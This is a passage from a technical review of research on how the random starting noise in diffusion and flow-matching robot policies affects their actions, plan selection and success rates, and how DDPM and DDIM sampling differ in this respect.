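Each prediction takes one evaluation of the action expert. The total loss is the usual flow matching loss plus λ times the penalty, with λ = 3 for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 5 for GR00T N1.7. Opposite noises have opposite temporal means, so the penalty applies to the part of the prediction that changes sign with the noise. With the penalty, a training step for $\pi_{0.5}$ took 1.7 times as long.

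The other correction needs no training. Before sampling starts, it subtracts the temporal mean from the noise at every step of the chunk, which adds no network evaluations.

For GR00T N1.7 on Fractal observations, the two corrections together reduced M from 5.59 to 1.53 and C from 0.87 to 0.39. On Bridge, they reduced M from 3.30 to 1.49 and C from 0.95 to 0.21. Subtracting the temporal mean alone lowered M only to 4.93 on Fractal, as we would expect if just 5% of the variation is in that mean. On Bridge, C was still 0.87 after this subtraction although hardly any bias remained, so C can be high even when the effect is very small.

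Success rates rose as well. On LIBERO, $\pi_{0.5}$ went from 93.8% to 98.6%, and on LIBERO-Plus, which changes things like the lighting and camera position, from 71.8% to 77.3%. GR00T N1.7 gained 1.8 and 1.2 points on these benchmarks, but got worse when the test changed the robot's starting state or the layout of objects. On a physical arm, with ten tasks and five trials of each, success rose from 40% to 68% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 28% to 60% for GR00T N1.7. With fifty trials, the 95% interval for the gain of $\pi_{0.5}$ is wide, from 8 to 45 points. Subtracting the temporal mean alone raised success by 10 points for either policy, with an interval that includes zero. Two tasks with cups remained almost unsolved throughout.

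To test whether reducing the noise in any way would help, Lee and colleagues compared several changes to the noise of the unmodified $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same 2,000 LIBERO episodes. Subtracting the temporal mean, which removes a tenth of the noise's expected squared length, raised success from 93.8% to 96.7%. Other ways of removing a tenth gave between 93.4% and 94.6%. Subtracting the mean and then scaling the remaining noise back up to its usual length gave 96.8%, and starting from no noise at all gave 95.7%. The temporal mean accounted for 62% of the variance the noise caused in the actions, compared with 3% for a random pattern over time of the same size.

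Pairing opposite noises in the penalty also worked better than pairing unrelated ones. Without subtraction, opposite noises gave success rates of 96.9% on LIBERO and 75.6% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 94.9% and 70.7% for unrelated noises. Too strong a penalty, at λ = 30, reduced success on LIBERO-Plus to 69.2%, below the original policy's rate.

The derivation holds under somewhat weaker assumptions than a normal distribution and an exact flow. With a finite number of Euler steps, the gain changes but stays positive. The shape of the motion within a chunk can follow any distribution, as long as the temporal mean of the actions is normal and independent of that shape. The theory does not cover a temporal mean with several modes. For example, if a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, its average sideways movement has two clusters. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the training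 penalty may also remove variety that is useful when several actions would work.

### Why the jerk can hide a shared push

The two findings are compatible if the jerk conceals the push that the actions reveal. A jerk is a norm, meaning a length without a direction, and taking a length can turn a shared shift into an interaction. Let the context contribute c = 1 or c = −1, and let the noise add z = 0.5 or z = −0.5. The sum c + z has no interaction, since the noise shifts it by the same amount in both contexts. Its absolute value behaves differently:

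| | c = 1 | c = −1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| z = −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All the row and column means are 1. Both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all the variance.

The jerk at a chunk boundary has the same form. Suppose the noise adds the same shift d to every action in the new chunk, and let J be the vector inside the norm without the shift. The jerk of the first new action involves two old actions, so the vector becomes J + d. For the next action, the shift enters with the opposite sign. From the third action on, all the actions in the formula carry the shift and it cancels. A uniform push of the kind Lee and colleagues found therefore affects exactly the two actions that count as the boundary in Wang's metric. The squared length of the first vector is

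$$\lVert J + d\rVert^2 = \lVert J\rVert^2 + 2\,J\cdot d + \lVert d\rVert^2.$$

The context determines the first term and the noise determines the last. The middle term depends on the angle between J and d, so the same push makes the transition rougher in one scene and smoother in another. If J is much longer than d and its direction varies across contexts, nearly all of the noise's effect on the jerk will be an interaction between noise and context.

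The 48 values Wang printed from one of his grids fit this pattern. Across the eight noises, the gaps in the first two contexts have a correlation of 0.95, so noises that produced a rough transition in one also did so in the other. The correlation between the first and sixth contexts is −0.84, an almost complete reversal. The gaps in the third and fourth contexts are barely related to those in the first. An unstructured interaction would usually give weak correlations, while a shared push measured as a length can give strong ones of either sign. The sample is small, though, and some of the contexts may be similar scenes.

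This explanation is an inference, because neither Wang nor Lee and colleagues decomposed the actions and the jerk from the same runs. If it is right, the noise main effect should be much larger for the vector J + d than for its length. The explanation may also be incomplete, because the cosines cover only the temporal mean, and the noise could affect the rest of the chunk quite differently from scene to scene.

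### How strongly the action responds

The size of the noise's effect also varies between scenes. *Let It Be Simple* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of very small changes in the noise. For each observation and noise, it computes the largest ratio of the change in the action to the change in the noise, which is the largest singular value of the noise-to-action map's Jacobian. In the one-number example, this ratio is σ(o).

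For the robot policies, the ratio of the change in action to the change in noise was mostly below 1, so small differences in noise became smaller differences in action. Image generators had ratios hundreds of times higher. The robot policies' ratios above 1 clustered around moments when the gripper was about to open or close, when a small change in the noise could alter the timing. Longer action chunks also produced more ratios above 1.

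How far the noise moves the action also depends on what the network learned to predict. *UniVEP* (Liang, Liang et al., 2026) compared networks that predict the velocity with networks that predict the finished action directly. Each test set had 2,004 observations, with the same eight noises used for each observation, and the network ran only once to produce each action. The variance across noises was between 2.6 and 121 times larger for the velocity networks, depending on the policy and the test set. A perfect single step would produce the mean action for every noise, so there would be no variance. To do this, a velocity network has to cancel the starting noise exactly, and any error in the cancellation remains in the action.

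### A few directions carry most of the effect

Most dimensions of a robot's noise may hardly affect its action. Ni and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles a single object. The policy produced chunks of four actions with seven numbers each, so the noise had 28 numbers. In each of 64 states that the policy had visited, they drew a noise sample, changed its numbers one at a time by 0.05, and recorded how the chunk changed. This gave a response matrix R for each state. They then averaged $RR^\top$ over the states and ranked the eigenvectors of the average, which are directions in noise space, by how much they move the action.

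The eight strongest directions held at least 97.9% of the total squared response for diffusion policies, and between 84.2% and 98.1% for flow matching policies. If all 28 directions mattered equally, eight would hold 28.6%. This concentration also suggests that different states share sensitive directions, because the average response would be spread over many more directions if each state had its own. However, a few very sensitive states could dominate the average. $RR^\top$ also measures how far the action moves but not which way, so the same noise direction could matter in every state and still have different effects.

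Seven of the 28 dimensions correspond to averages over time, one for each number in an action. They may make up most of the leading eight, but the concentration alone is not enough to conclude that.

Ni and colleagues used the leading directions to improve policies without retraining them. A small controller learned by trial and error to set the noise along eight directions, while the rest stayed random. On the hardest of the three tasks, fitting a square nut onto a peg, it reached 83.8% success with the eight strongest directions, 34.6% with eight random ones and 49.8% with the eight weakest. Because the weakest directions did better than random ones, a direction's usefulness does not seem to depend only on how much it moves the action. Controlling more directions did not reliably help, as success was 71.4% with the top four, 12.9% with 16 and 44.5% with all 28. Each of these figures comes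 from a single training run. On a humanoid robot that had to put a screwdriver on a plate, the method raised success from two out of ten trials to six out of ten, but ten trials are too few for a firm conclusion.

*LoRN* (Liu, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) found that a controller can have a large effect by setting only a few numbers, even when nobody has looked for the sensitive directions. The paper mainly studies world-action models, which generate a prediction of future video together with the action and start from separate noise for each. In three such models, redrawing the video noise changed the action 3.3 to 6.1 times as much as redrawing the action noise. An analysis of these models that varies only the action noise would therefore miss most of the noise's effect.

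Cosmos3-Edge, one of the models, uses video noise made up of 506,880 numbers. Liu and colleagues' controller outputs only 32 numbers, which a fixed random projection turns into full-sized noise. The method mixes this with fresh Gaussian noise in proportions that keep the noise vector's usual length, because Cosmos3-Edge failed when its noise was more than 5% too long or too short. Over ten combinations of model and task, the average success rate rose from 43.0% to 69.2%. Using 256 numbers instead of 32 brought no consistent gain on Cosmos3-Edge.

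Because the 32 directions were random, this result shows that a small set of controls is enough to steer the policy, but not that a small set of directions accounts for most of the effect. The evidence for that comes from the measurements by Ni and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the controller needs to know the scene. On seven tasks with smaller policies, they replaced the controller's observations with zeros, so it drew noise from the same distribution in every scene. Success fell by only 2 to 4 points on two tasks but by 21 to 64 points on the other five, so adapting the noise to the scene worked much better on most of the tasks. A fixed noise vector can still work well for a whole task. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) improved policies by using one well-chosen vector at every call.

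## Does the noise choose between different plans, and does it decide success?

Diffusion became popular in robot control partly because researchers expected it to keep alternative plans separate. Chi and colleagues illustrated this with the T-shaped block in the Push-T task. Over repeated rollouts, their policy went around the block on both sides, but it committed to one side in each rollout. Two older methods favoured one side, and a third failed to commit to either. In their account, the starting noise determines which plan the sample heads towards, and the random noise that their sampler adds at later steps can still move it to another.

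The robot sticks with one plan even though every call uses fresh noise, probably because of the observation. Once the first chunk has moved the gripper to the left, the scene is no longer symmetrical, and going left is more likely for almost any noise. If so, the noise would matter when the robot first chooses a side and much less afterwards.

### How a random number can pick a side

Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead, and the demonstrators passed it 5 cm to the left in 70% of cases and 5 cm to the right in the rest. If the action is a single number, exact flow matching preserves the order of the noise values, so the lowest 70% of them send the robot left. The border is at z = 0.52, so a draw of 0.5 sends the robot left and 0.6 sends it right.

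*MOSS* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for whole action chunks. If the flow is continuous and reproduces the action distribution exactly, each plan has its own region of noise, and the probability of drawing noise from it equals the plan's share of the actions. The observation therefore determines which plans are available and how likely each one is, and the noise determines which one the robot carries out.

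The action has to jump by 10 cm as z passes 0.52, but a trained network with a smooth output turns this jump into a slope. For noise values on the slope, the robot moves into the obstacle. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proved that the flatter the noise-to-action map is relative to the distance between plans, the fewer plans a policy can produce with more than a given probability.

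They also trained flow policies on four simulated navigation tasks. On the tasks with two and four routes, the action changed sharply from one route to another as the noise varied, hardly any noise led to an in-between path, and success was 99% or higher. On the two tasks with 16 routes, the action changed more gradually with the noise, about half of the in-between noises gave invalid paths, and success fell to 47% and 41%. On those two tasks, the noise decided both which route the robot took and whether it arrived.

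### Three tests that found one plan

Pan and colleagues looked for separate plans in trained flow policies and found none. They chose states where several plans seemed most likely to appear: the symmetry axis in Push-T, the start of a simulated kitchen task that allows several first steps, and the moment before insertion in Tool-Hang, where human demonstrators had paused for varying lengths of time. At each state they generated many actions from different noises. The actions formed a single cluster every time, and in Push-T they all went to the same side. The actions with the highest estimated return were spread evenly through the cluster.

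They then compared success rates under three ways of using the noise:

| Task | Random noise | Zero noise | Mean action over 64 noises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Hang | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The mean action is a stricter test for separate plans than zero noise. Zero noise is one possible noise vector, and it causes trouble only near a border between two regions. In the obstacle example, it sends the robot left, as most other draws do. If both sides were equally common, symmetry would send the robot straight into the obstacle. Averaging mixes the plans whatever their shares. For example, with 70% of actions at −5 cm and 30% at +5 cm, the mean is −2 cm, which nobody demonstrated. Since using the mean action lowered success by only 2 to 4 points, widely separated plans must have been rare at moments when the choice mattered.

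For the last test, Pan and colleagues ran a trained flow policy from zero noise and recorded its actions as new demonstrations, so that there was only one action to learn for each state. They then trained fresh policies on this data. Compared with training on the human data, the success rate of flow policies fell from 78% to 72%, while that of regression policies, which predict a single action without noise, rose from 58% to 64%. Flow still did better, so the presence of several plans in the data cannot fully explain its advantage. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so variety in the human demonstrations may account for a good part of the original gap. That variety could include differences in timing as well as separate plans.

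Across 28 benchmarks, flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks, mainly ones that need high precision. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) also concludes that the existence of several possible plans is not the main reason for such gaps, and attributes them to how each training method handles prediction errors. The policies it proposes cannot explicitly represent more than one plan, and it recommends them for tasks where this limitation seldom matters.

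The kitchen task contains several plans, since the demonstrators completed its subtasks in different orders. Over 1,000 rollouts per method, the robot reproduced this variety about equally well with random noise, with zero noise, and with a regression policy. So the order must have depended on differences between observations. Pan and colleagues explain this by the sparseness of the data. An observation consists of many numbers, and two demonstrations rarely show different actions for nearly the same observation. The network can therefore fit both demonstrations by switching plans when the observation changes slightly. In the variance decomposition, a choice of plan that looks random to someone watching the robot would count towards the observation effect.

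### Demonstrations that contain a real choice

These benchmarks reveal little about data in which the same observation really does lead to different actions. Datres and colleagues estimated how common that is by taking demonstrated states with similar observations and counting the clusters among the actions that followed. On their own navigation tasks the method recovered the true number of routes almost exactly. These are its averages for robot data, looking 10 or 30 actions ahead:

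| Demonstrations | Plans, 10 actions ahead | Plans, 30 actions ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Tissue grasping, physical robot | 1.47 | 2.27 |

A dataset average near 1 can hide a few moments with a genuine choice, but most states in the simulated benchmarks offer none.

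The tissue-grasping data were recorded on a surgical robot and include two ways to grasp by design. A regression policy averaged the two and never succeeded. Another policy collapsed to one of the two grasps during training and still succeeded 85% of the time, so a policy can succeed without learning every plan, as long as it does not average them.

Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, make the case for taking several plans seriously, while agreeing that they matter only in some phases of a task. They recorded balanced demonstrations of two strategies from the same starting situation: grasping a cup by its rim or its handle, picking a carrot or a daikon, pushing one of two blocks, and pushing a T-shaped block along an upper or a lower path. They measured balance as

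$$\gamma = \frac{2\min(n_1, n_2)}{n_1+n_2},$$

where n₁ and n₂ count the successful rollouts that used each strategy. It is 1 for an even split and 0 if the robot uses only one. On the physical robots, flow matching used both strategies and a deterministic policy used only one. In a simulated room with four gaps in a wall, 100 flow matching rollouts divided almost evenly among the gaps (20, 24, 29 and 24, with three unaccounted for). *LeWAM* (2026) reports a similar contrast with two doors. Its flow version used both, while its deterministic version mostly took the lower one and sometimes hit a wall.

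Push-T results thus support both sides of the debate. The data seem to matter more than the task. Jia and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations of each path from one fixed start, whereas the Push-T data that Datres and colleagues analysed contain almost no states with two plans. The number of demonstrations and the length of training also matter. On the cup task, flow matching drifted strongly towards one grasp when Jia and colleagues cut the demonstrations from 200 to 50, or doubled the training from 400 to 800 passes through the data. Differences in training or sampling might also explain why Chi and colleagues saw the robot go around either side of the T-shaped block and Pan and colleagues saw it use only one, although nobody has tested this.

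Jia and colleagues propose a policy that starts from a blend of the robot's recent actions and Gaussian noise. A small network sets the proportions from the current observation, using more noise at junctions and less in narrow passages. The policy balanced strategies about as well as ordinary flow matching, which suggests that most calls to the policy don't need the full amount of noise.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the noise predicts the route. They ran an ordinary flow policy 1,000 times on a task with four routes, and 939 rollouts reached the goal. For each of these, they took the eight vertical components of the first chunk's noise, one per action. From the lowest route to the highest, these components averaged −0.30, −0.18, 0.14 and 0.29. The average of eight standard normal numbers has a variance of 0.125, and the differences between routes account for about 43% of that. So the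 temporal mean of the first noise vector carries a good deal of information about the route, in the direction one would expect from the shared push that Lee and colleagues measured. Their theory does not cover several modes, but here the push seems to help select one.

The rest of the first noise vector and the noise in later calls can also change the outcome. When Ma and colleagues shifted the noise towards the average noise for the lowest route, the robot took that route in 62% of rollouts, up from about 20%. The same shift for the highest route raised its share from about 26% to 56%. They then trained policies with a separate region of noise for each plan, so a user can request a plan by drawing noise from its region. On physical robots, this produced the requested plan 84% of the time, compared with 41% for a policy that received the plan as an extra input.

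The question is still open for large VLAs. Ma and colleagues have not tested their method on one, and both Pan and colleagues and Datres and colleagues leave large, varied datasets to future work. Pan and colleagues do provide some indirect evidence. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on LIBERO with flow matching and with squared-error regression, and the regression version scored within 5 points of the flow version on all four parts of the benchmark. But LIBERO offers about one plan per observation, so this comparison was unlikely to show a benefit from keeping different plans separate.

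### One noise vector for every call

Even when there are no separate plans to choose between, the noise can determine whether a robot succeeds. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil and colleagues left the policy's weights unchanged and gave it the same noise vector at every call instead of drawing fresh noise. They tried many vectors on a task, kept the one with the highest average reward, and tested it from new starting states. The simplest search draws vectors at random. The cross-entropy method is more efficient: it draws a batch, keeps the best vectors, and samples the next batch around them.

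The best fixed vector beat fresh noise on 46 of 51 tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Success with fresh noise | Success with the best fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| franka_sim | 1 | 38.5% | 96.0% |
| robomimic | 4 | 46.0% | 63.1% |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | 92.0% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 10 | 81.6% | 95.2% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 10 | 80.4% | 93.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 7 | 63.0% | 93.4% |
| DexMimicGen | 5 | 74.2% | 80.3% |
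| Physical robot arm | 4 | 57.5% | 88.5% |

The LIBERO results come from SmolVLA, a small VLA, and the SimplerEnv results from GR00T N1.5. Some of these figures are optimistic because they show the best vector from a large search. When Patil and colleagues repeated the SimplerEnv search three times with smaller budgets, the average success rate was 83%. In one of those searches, for placing a carrot on a plate, the best vector reached only 51%, against 72% for fresh noise. On robomimic's Square task, the best fixed vector was also worse than fresh noise, at 43% against 52%.

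The clearest demonstration used a physical arm that had to pick up a cube. With fresh noise, it succeeded in 40 of 50 attempts. Patil and colleagues tried only six noise vectors, 25 times each, then tested the best and the worst another 50 times each. The best succeeded 49 times and the worst twice. The policy was the same in both cases, and with this many trials chance cannot explain the difference.

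The other physical tasks had smaller tests. In tests of 25 attempts, success at assembling a piston rose from 60% to 88%. In tests of ten attempts, success at pushing a cup to a mark rose from 40% to 100%. For the task of picking up a banana, they searched with the banana in one place. Success there rose from 30% to 100%, but over 50 test attempts that included other places on the table, it rose from 50% to 68%.

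A noise vector that works well on one task often fails on another. For each part of LIBERO, Patil and colleagues took the best vectors for individual tasks and ran them on all ten tasks in that part. One vector succeeded every time on two LIBERO-Goal tasks and never on four others. The best all-round vector for LIBERO-Goal matched or beat fresh noise on seven tasks, but on another it succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 68% for fresh noise. Its average success rate was 79.0%, compared with 81.6% for fresh noise. The best all-round vectors for the other two parts also averaged less than fresh noise, with 80.0% against 92.0% on LIBERO-Object and 77.8% against 80.4% on LIBERO-Spatial.

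Searching on two related tasks at once gave better results. One noise vector raised average success at opening and closing a drawer from 74.5% to 97.8%, and another raised the average for two tasks with an eggplant from 42.0% to 74.5%. These results fit the mixture of shared and scene-specific effects in the previous section, in that a noise vector can be useful in several related scenes without being good in general.

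### Letting a second policy choose the noise

If the best noise depends on the scene, it makes sense to choose it separately for each call. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduced DSRL, which does this. Like the noise controllers in the previous section, DSRL uses a small second policy that learns by trial and error to choose z based on the observation. It treats the original policy as part of the environment, so it doesn't need that policy's weights or gradients through the sampling chain.

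On a physical arm, DSRL raised success at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 out of 10 attempts to 9 after about 40 practice episodes. With $\pi_0$, successes out of 20 attempts rose from 5 to 18 for switching on a toaster and from 15 to 19 for putting a spoon on a plate. On one simulated LIBERO task, $\pi_0$'s success rate rose from about 20% to about 100%. The policy could already produce the actions that led to these successes, but random noise seldom produced them in the right sequence.

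Wagenmaker and colleagues also point out that many noises can lead to nearly the same action, especially when the demonstrators all acted alike. One version of DSRL uses this by first learning how valuable each action is and then computing which action each noise would produce. It can therefore estimate the value of noises the robot has never tried. On a simulated task, this version learned from about half as many samples.

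Patil and colleagues found that DSRL failed to improve $\pi_0$ when it had to set all 1,600 of the policy's noise numbers, but worked when it set only 32 and repeated them for each of the 50 actions in a chunk. Repeated noise is equal to its temporal mean, so controlling the mean was enough for large gains. The rest of the noise still has some influence, since Patil and colleagues' own search method did worse when they limited it to repeated noise.

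### Why zero noise can work while some vectors fail

Pan and colleagues could replace random noise with zeros with almost no loss in performance, while Patil and colleagues raised the success rate from 4% to 98% by changing the noise. Part of this difference may come from the policies, since the two sets of tests share no task, but both findings could be true of a single policy.

A success rate under random noise is an average, so it can match the rate for one particular noise vector even when other vectors do much better or worse. Patil and colleagues tested 400 fixed vectors on the simulated cube task, each from 50 starting states, and success rates ranged from about 5% to nearly 100%. Zero noise is also unusual because its temporal mean is zero, so by Lee and colleagues' account it should not push the robot in any direction.

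Repeating the same noise vector at every call probably matters even more. Suppose the noise shifts each chunk sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and a rollout takes 25 calls. With fresh noise at each call, the shifts partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 5 mm. A fixed vector that shifts the first chunk by 1 mm shifts the others by the same amount, for a total of 25 mm. A real policy uses its observations to correct some of this drift, but a constant shift is still more likely than fresh noise to cause a miss or prevent one. When Patil and colleagues tested cup pushing with fresh noise, all six failures were pushes that stopped short of the mark. A vector that moves the arm slightly further at each call would fix those failures without changing the plan.

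This also means that a fixed-vector experiment measures something different from the effect of noise in an ordinary rollout. The success rates of 4% and 98% show how noise can affect success when it stays the same throughout, but not that the noise in any single call caused one of the ten failures with fresh noise.

The tasks fall into three groups. In Kitchen, Tool-Hang and Push-T with the usual data, the policy has one cluster of actions at the states examined, and random, zero and averaged noise give similar results. In navigation tasks with several routes, and in Jia and colleagues' tasks with balanced demonstrations, the noise helps determine the plan. In cube picking and many LIBERO tasks, particular fixed vectors do far better or worse than fresh noise, but nobody has checked whether they change the plan or only shift the same motion by a few millimetres. A task can belong to more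 than one group. In a simulated obstacle course, Patil and colleagues found that different fixed vectors sent the robot along different routes, including one absent from the demonstrations.

### When the average action is a fair summary

Whether an explanation can use the action averaged over noise depends on how many clusters the actions form in the given context. With one cluster, the average lies among the actions the policy would actually take, and Pan and colleagues showed that a robot can carry it out with little loss. It is then reasonable to describe the policy's behaviour by this average and treat the noise as variation around it.

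With several clusters, the average may be an action the robot would never take, like the −2 cm that leads into the obstacle. An attribution averaged over seeds can have the same problem. It is safer to describe each cluster separately, along with the share of noise draws that lead to it. Several plans may exist only at certain moments, so the samples have to come from the context being explained, and one check at the start of a task is not enough.

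## Does the starting noise still determine the action under every sampler?

For a given observation, the starting noise determines the action under flow matching and DDIM, but not under DDPM. DDPM, the original sampler for diffusion models, draws new noise at every step except the last. Some newer policies cause a different problem because they start from the robot's recent motion instead of pure noise, which makes the starting point depend on the situation.

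### One network, two samplers

A diffusion network receives a noisy chunk $x_k$ and the observation, and predicts the noise in the chunk, $\hat\varepsilon_k$. The number $\alpha_k$ sets how much of the chunk is action and how much is noise. It is close to 0 at the start, where k = 0 and $x_0 = z$, and reaches 1 at the end. Removing the predicted noise gives an estimate of the finished action:

$$\hat a_k = \frac{x_k - \sqrt{1-\alpha_k}\,\hat\varepsilon_k}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}$$

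The sampler then puts a smaller amount of noise back. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced DDIM and wrote both samplers as versions of one update. The DDPM version is

$$x_{k+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{k+1}}\,\hat a_k + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{k+1}-s_k^2}\;\hat\varepsilon_k + s_k w_k, \qquad s_k^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_{k+1}}{1-\alpha_k}\Big(1-\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k+1}}\Big),$$

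where $w_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise. DDIM sets $s_k$ to zero:

$$x_{k+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{k+1}}\,\hat a_k + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{k+1}}\;\hat\varepsilon_k$$

Both samplers put back noise with a total variance of $1-\alpha_{k+1}$. DDIM takes all of it from the predicted noise, which the network computed from $x_k$ and so ultimately from z and o. DDPM takes only part of it from there and replaces the rest with $w_k$. Over K steps, its action is therefore a function of many draws:

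$$a = f(o, z, w_0, \dots, w_{K-2})$$

The two samplers can use the same trained network because the training objective does not depend on $s_k$. In *The Effect of Stochasticity in Score-Based Diffusion Sampling*, Schaeffer, Rosa and Valle (2025) show that with exact predictions and infinitely small steps, the output distribution is the same however much noise the sampler adds, so the observation effect and the within-context variance also stay the same. The share of the within-context variance that comes from z does change.

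### How much of the starting noise DDPM keeps

If its predictions are exact and its steps are small, DDPM reverses the process that turned actions into noise during training. That process ends in nearly pure noise whatever the action was, so the starting noise and the final action are almost independent.

The one-number example shows the size of the effect. The demonstrated positions again follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ = 2 cm. If the predictions are exact, raising z by 1 changes the average DDPM action by

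$$\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_0}\,\sigma^2}{1-\alpha_0+\alpha_0\sigma^2}.$$

With $\alpha_0$ = 0.0001 and many small steps, the samplers compare as follows:

| Sampler | Change in the average action when z rises by 1 | Standard deviation of the action |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| DDPM | 0.04 cm | 2 cm |
| DDPM without the fresh noise | 0.04 cm | 0.04 cm |

Under DDPM, z accounts for 0.04% of the within-context variance, and the fresh noise $w_k$ drawn at later steps accounts for the rest. Deleting $w_k$ makes the action a function of o and z again, but it doesn't restore the influence of z. The sampler puts back too little of the predicted noise, so every action ends up close to the mean. DDIM avoids this by increasing the coefficient of $\hat\varepsilon_k$ to make up for the missing $w_k$.

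Schaeffer and colleagues describe the same mechanism in continuous time. A sampler that adds noise also needs a stronger pull towards likely outputs, to keep the noise from spreading the samples too widely. This pull also reduces differences between starting points. If the predictions are exact, two different starting distributions become more alike during sampling when the sampler adds noise, but the difference between them stays constant when it adds none. *The Blessing of Randomness* (2023), a paper on image editing, proves a similar result. These theorems concern the Kullback-Leibler divergence between whole distributions, not the paths of individual samples.

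Song and colleagues had already found that DDIM generates images with similar overall content from the same starting noise even when the number of steps changes, whereas DDPM does not.

### Wang's comparison of three samplers

Wang tested the samplers on a robot policy by keeping the weights of one Diffusion Policy checkpoint fixed and changing only the sampling rule. In each of 8 contexts, he moved the starting noise along a chosen direction and recorded the jerk at the chunk boundary. These are the mean correlations between the size of the push and his two measures of jerk:

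| Sampler | Boundary gap | Jerk of the first new action |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.114 | 0.052 |
| DDPM, later variance set to zero | 0.114 | 0.052 |
| DDIM | 0.961 | 0.927 |

The zero-variance sampler's low mean correlation was not the result of strong correlations of opposite sign cancelling out. Wang looked for a range of pushes over which the response was nearly linear, but found none that met his minimum width in any of the 8 contexts.

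Wang concludes that fresh noise cannot fully explain why DDPM loses the signal, since removing it changed nothing. He says the DDPM updates "remix and distort" the direction carried by the starting noise, even when they are deterministic.

The one-number example suggests a simpler explanation, that the updates shrink the signal rather than remix it. The action should hardly change with z if the signal is shrunk, but should still change a good deal, though irregularly, if it is remixed. The correlations do not settle which is right. Shrinking alone would not explain the low values, because in a perfectly repeatable test even a tiny response would have a correlation near 1 if it were linear. But if anything else varies slightly between runs, it can hide a weak signal. DDIM's correlation of 0.961 leaves about 8% of the variation in the gap unexplained. If that remainder were random and just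 as large under DDPM, a response 50 times weaker, as in the example, would have a correlation of about 0.07.

The zero-variance result is also doubtful for a more basic reason. Removing the fresh noise should change the actions, and therefore the correlations, at least slightly, but both averages match those of ordinary DDPM to three decimals. The new setting may never have taken effect, in which case Wang compared only two samplers and has no evidence for remixing.

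Wang does not report how many steps each sampler took, or whether he held the later draws fixed while he moved z. If the draws were new in every run, a low correlation under DDPM would be expected. He also used a single checkpoint and measured only jerk, which is a length and can respond irregularly even when the action does not. Measuring the whole action chunk under zero-variance DDPM, with everything else held fixed, would show whether the action changes irregularly or barely changes as z moves.

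The difference between DDPM and DDIM is large and agrees with the theory, so it is probably real. For policies sampled with DDPM, experiments that vary only the starting noise z will miss most of the randomness. This affects fewer policies than it once did. According to *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, DDIM has gradually become the standard choice because it is more efficient.

Fine-tuning a policy with reinforcement learning can bring back noise at later sampling steps. Many of these methods need the probability of each sampling step, and a deterministic step has no usable probability density. *RL-100* (2025), which covers such training on physical robots, therefore describes a version of DDIM that adds some fresh noise, and notes that these methods can use only the steps with added noise.

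### Counting every draw as an input

A sampler that adds fresh noise still gives a reproducible action if the program draws all the random numbers beforehand and reuses them. In *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) save the observation, the starting noise and every later draw for each call to the policy during training. After changing the network's weights, they rerun the denoising chain with the saved draws and trace gradients back through every step. Their training method, PPO, needs the policy to keep some randomness once these draws are fixed, so they also add a little noise to the finished action. Reproducing the action that the robot carried out requires that draw too.

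With this approach, z in the earlier formulas stands for the whole list of draws. The draws are independent of the observation, so the variance decomposition works as before. A matched-noise comparison has to reuse the whole list, because two DDPM actions with the same initial noise but different later draws can differ almost as much as two unrelated samples. For a chunk of 900 numbers and 100 steps, the list contains 90,000 random numbers.

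*MOSAIC* (Bodmer, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) uses the same list to steer existing diffusion models around new obstacles. It samples many lists, runs each one through the full chain, and moves the average list towards those that gave good results. The average of two lists that lead to different routes may lead to neither route, so *MOSAIC* keeps a separate average for each route. In a navigation test, this reached 67% success, compared with 46% for a method with one average, although the two methods also differ in other ways. Adding a penalty for unusual paths raised success to 81%.

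### Starting points that carry information

*Action-to-Action Flow Matching* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the random start. Its policy, A2A, encodes the robot's last eight actions as 512 numbers, and a flow network guided by the camera image moves this code towards a code for the next eight actions. The recent actions are part of the policy's information about the situation, so they belong to o. The action is then a function of o alone, so the within-context variance is zero.

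In a navigation task with a route on either side of an obstacle, A2A always took the same route, although the demonstrations contained both. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the past actions was enough to make it use the other route as well. Jia, Li and colleagues also found that A2A was more sensitive to changes in the robot's initial pose than policies that start from pure noise. This is a drawback of putting information about the robot's history into the starting point.

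Other policies mix information and noise. The one that He and colleagues propose, ProAct, first predicts a rough motion p(o) from recent actions and the scene, then starts the flow from

$$x_0 = p(o) + L(o)\,z,$$

where z is ordinary Gaussian noise. The matrix L(o) sets how far the start can stray from the proposal and in which directions. The policy predicts it too, and allows more noise when the proposal seems to fit the expected future poorly. On physical robots, success was 72.0% when the flow started from plain Gaussian noise, 70.7% from the last action chunk and 78.7% from the full proposal, so the information in the start affects how well the policy works.

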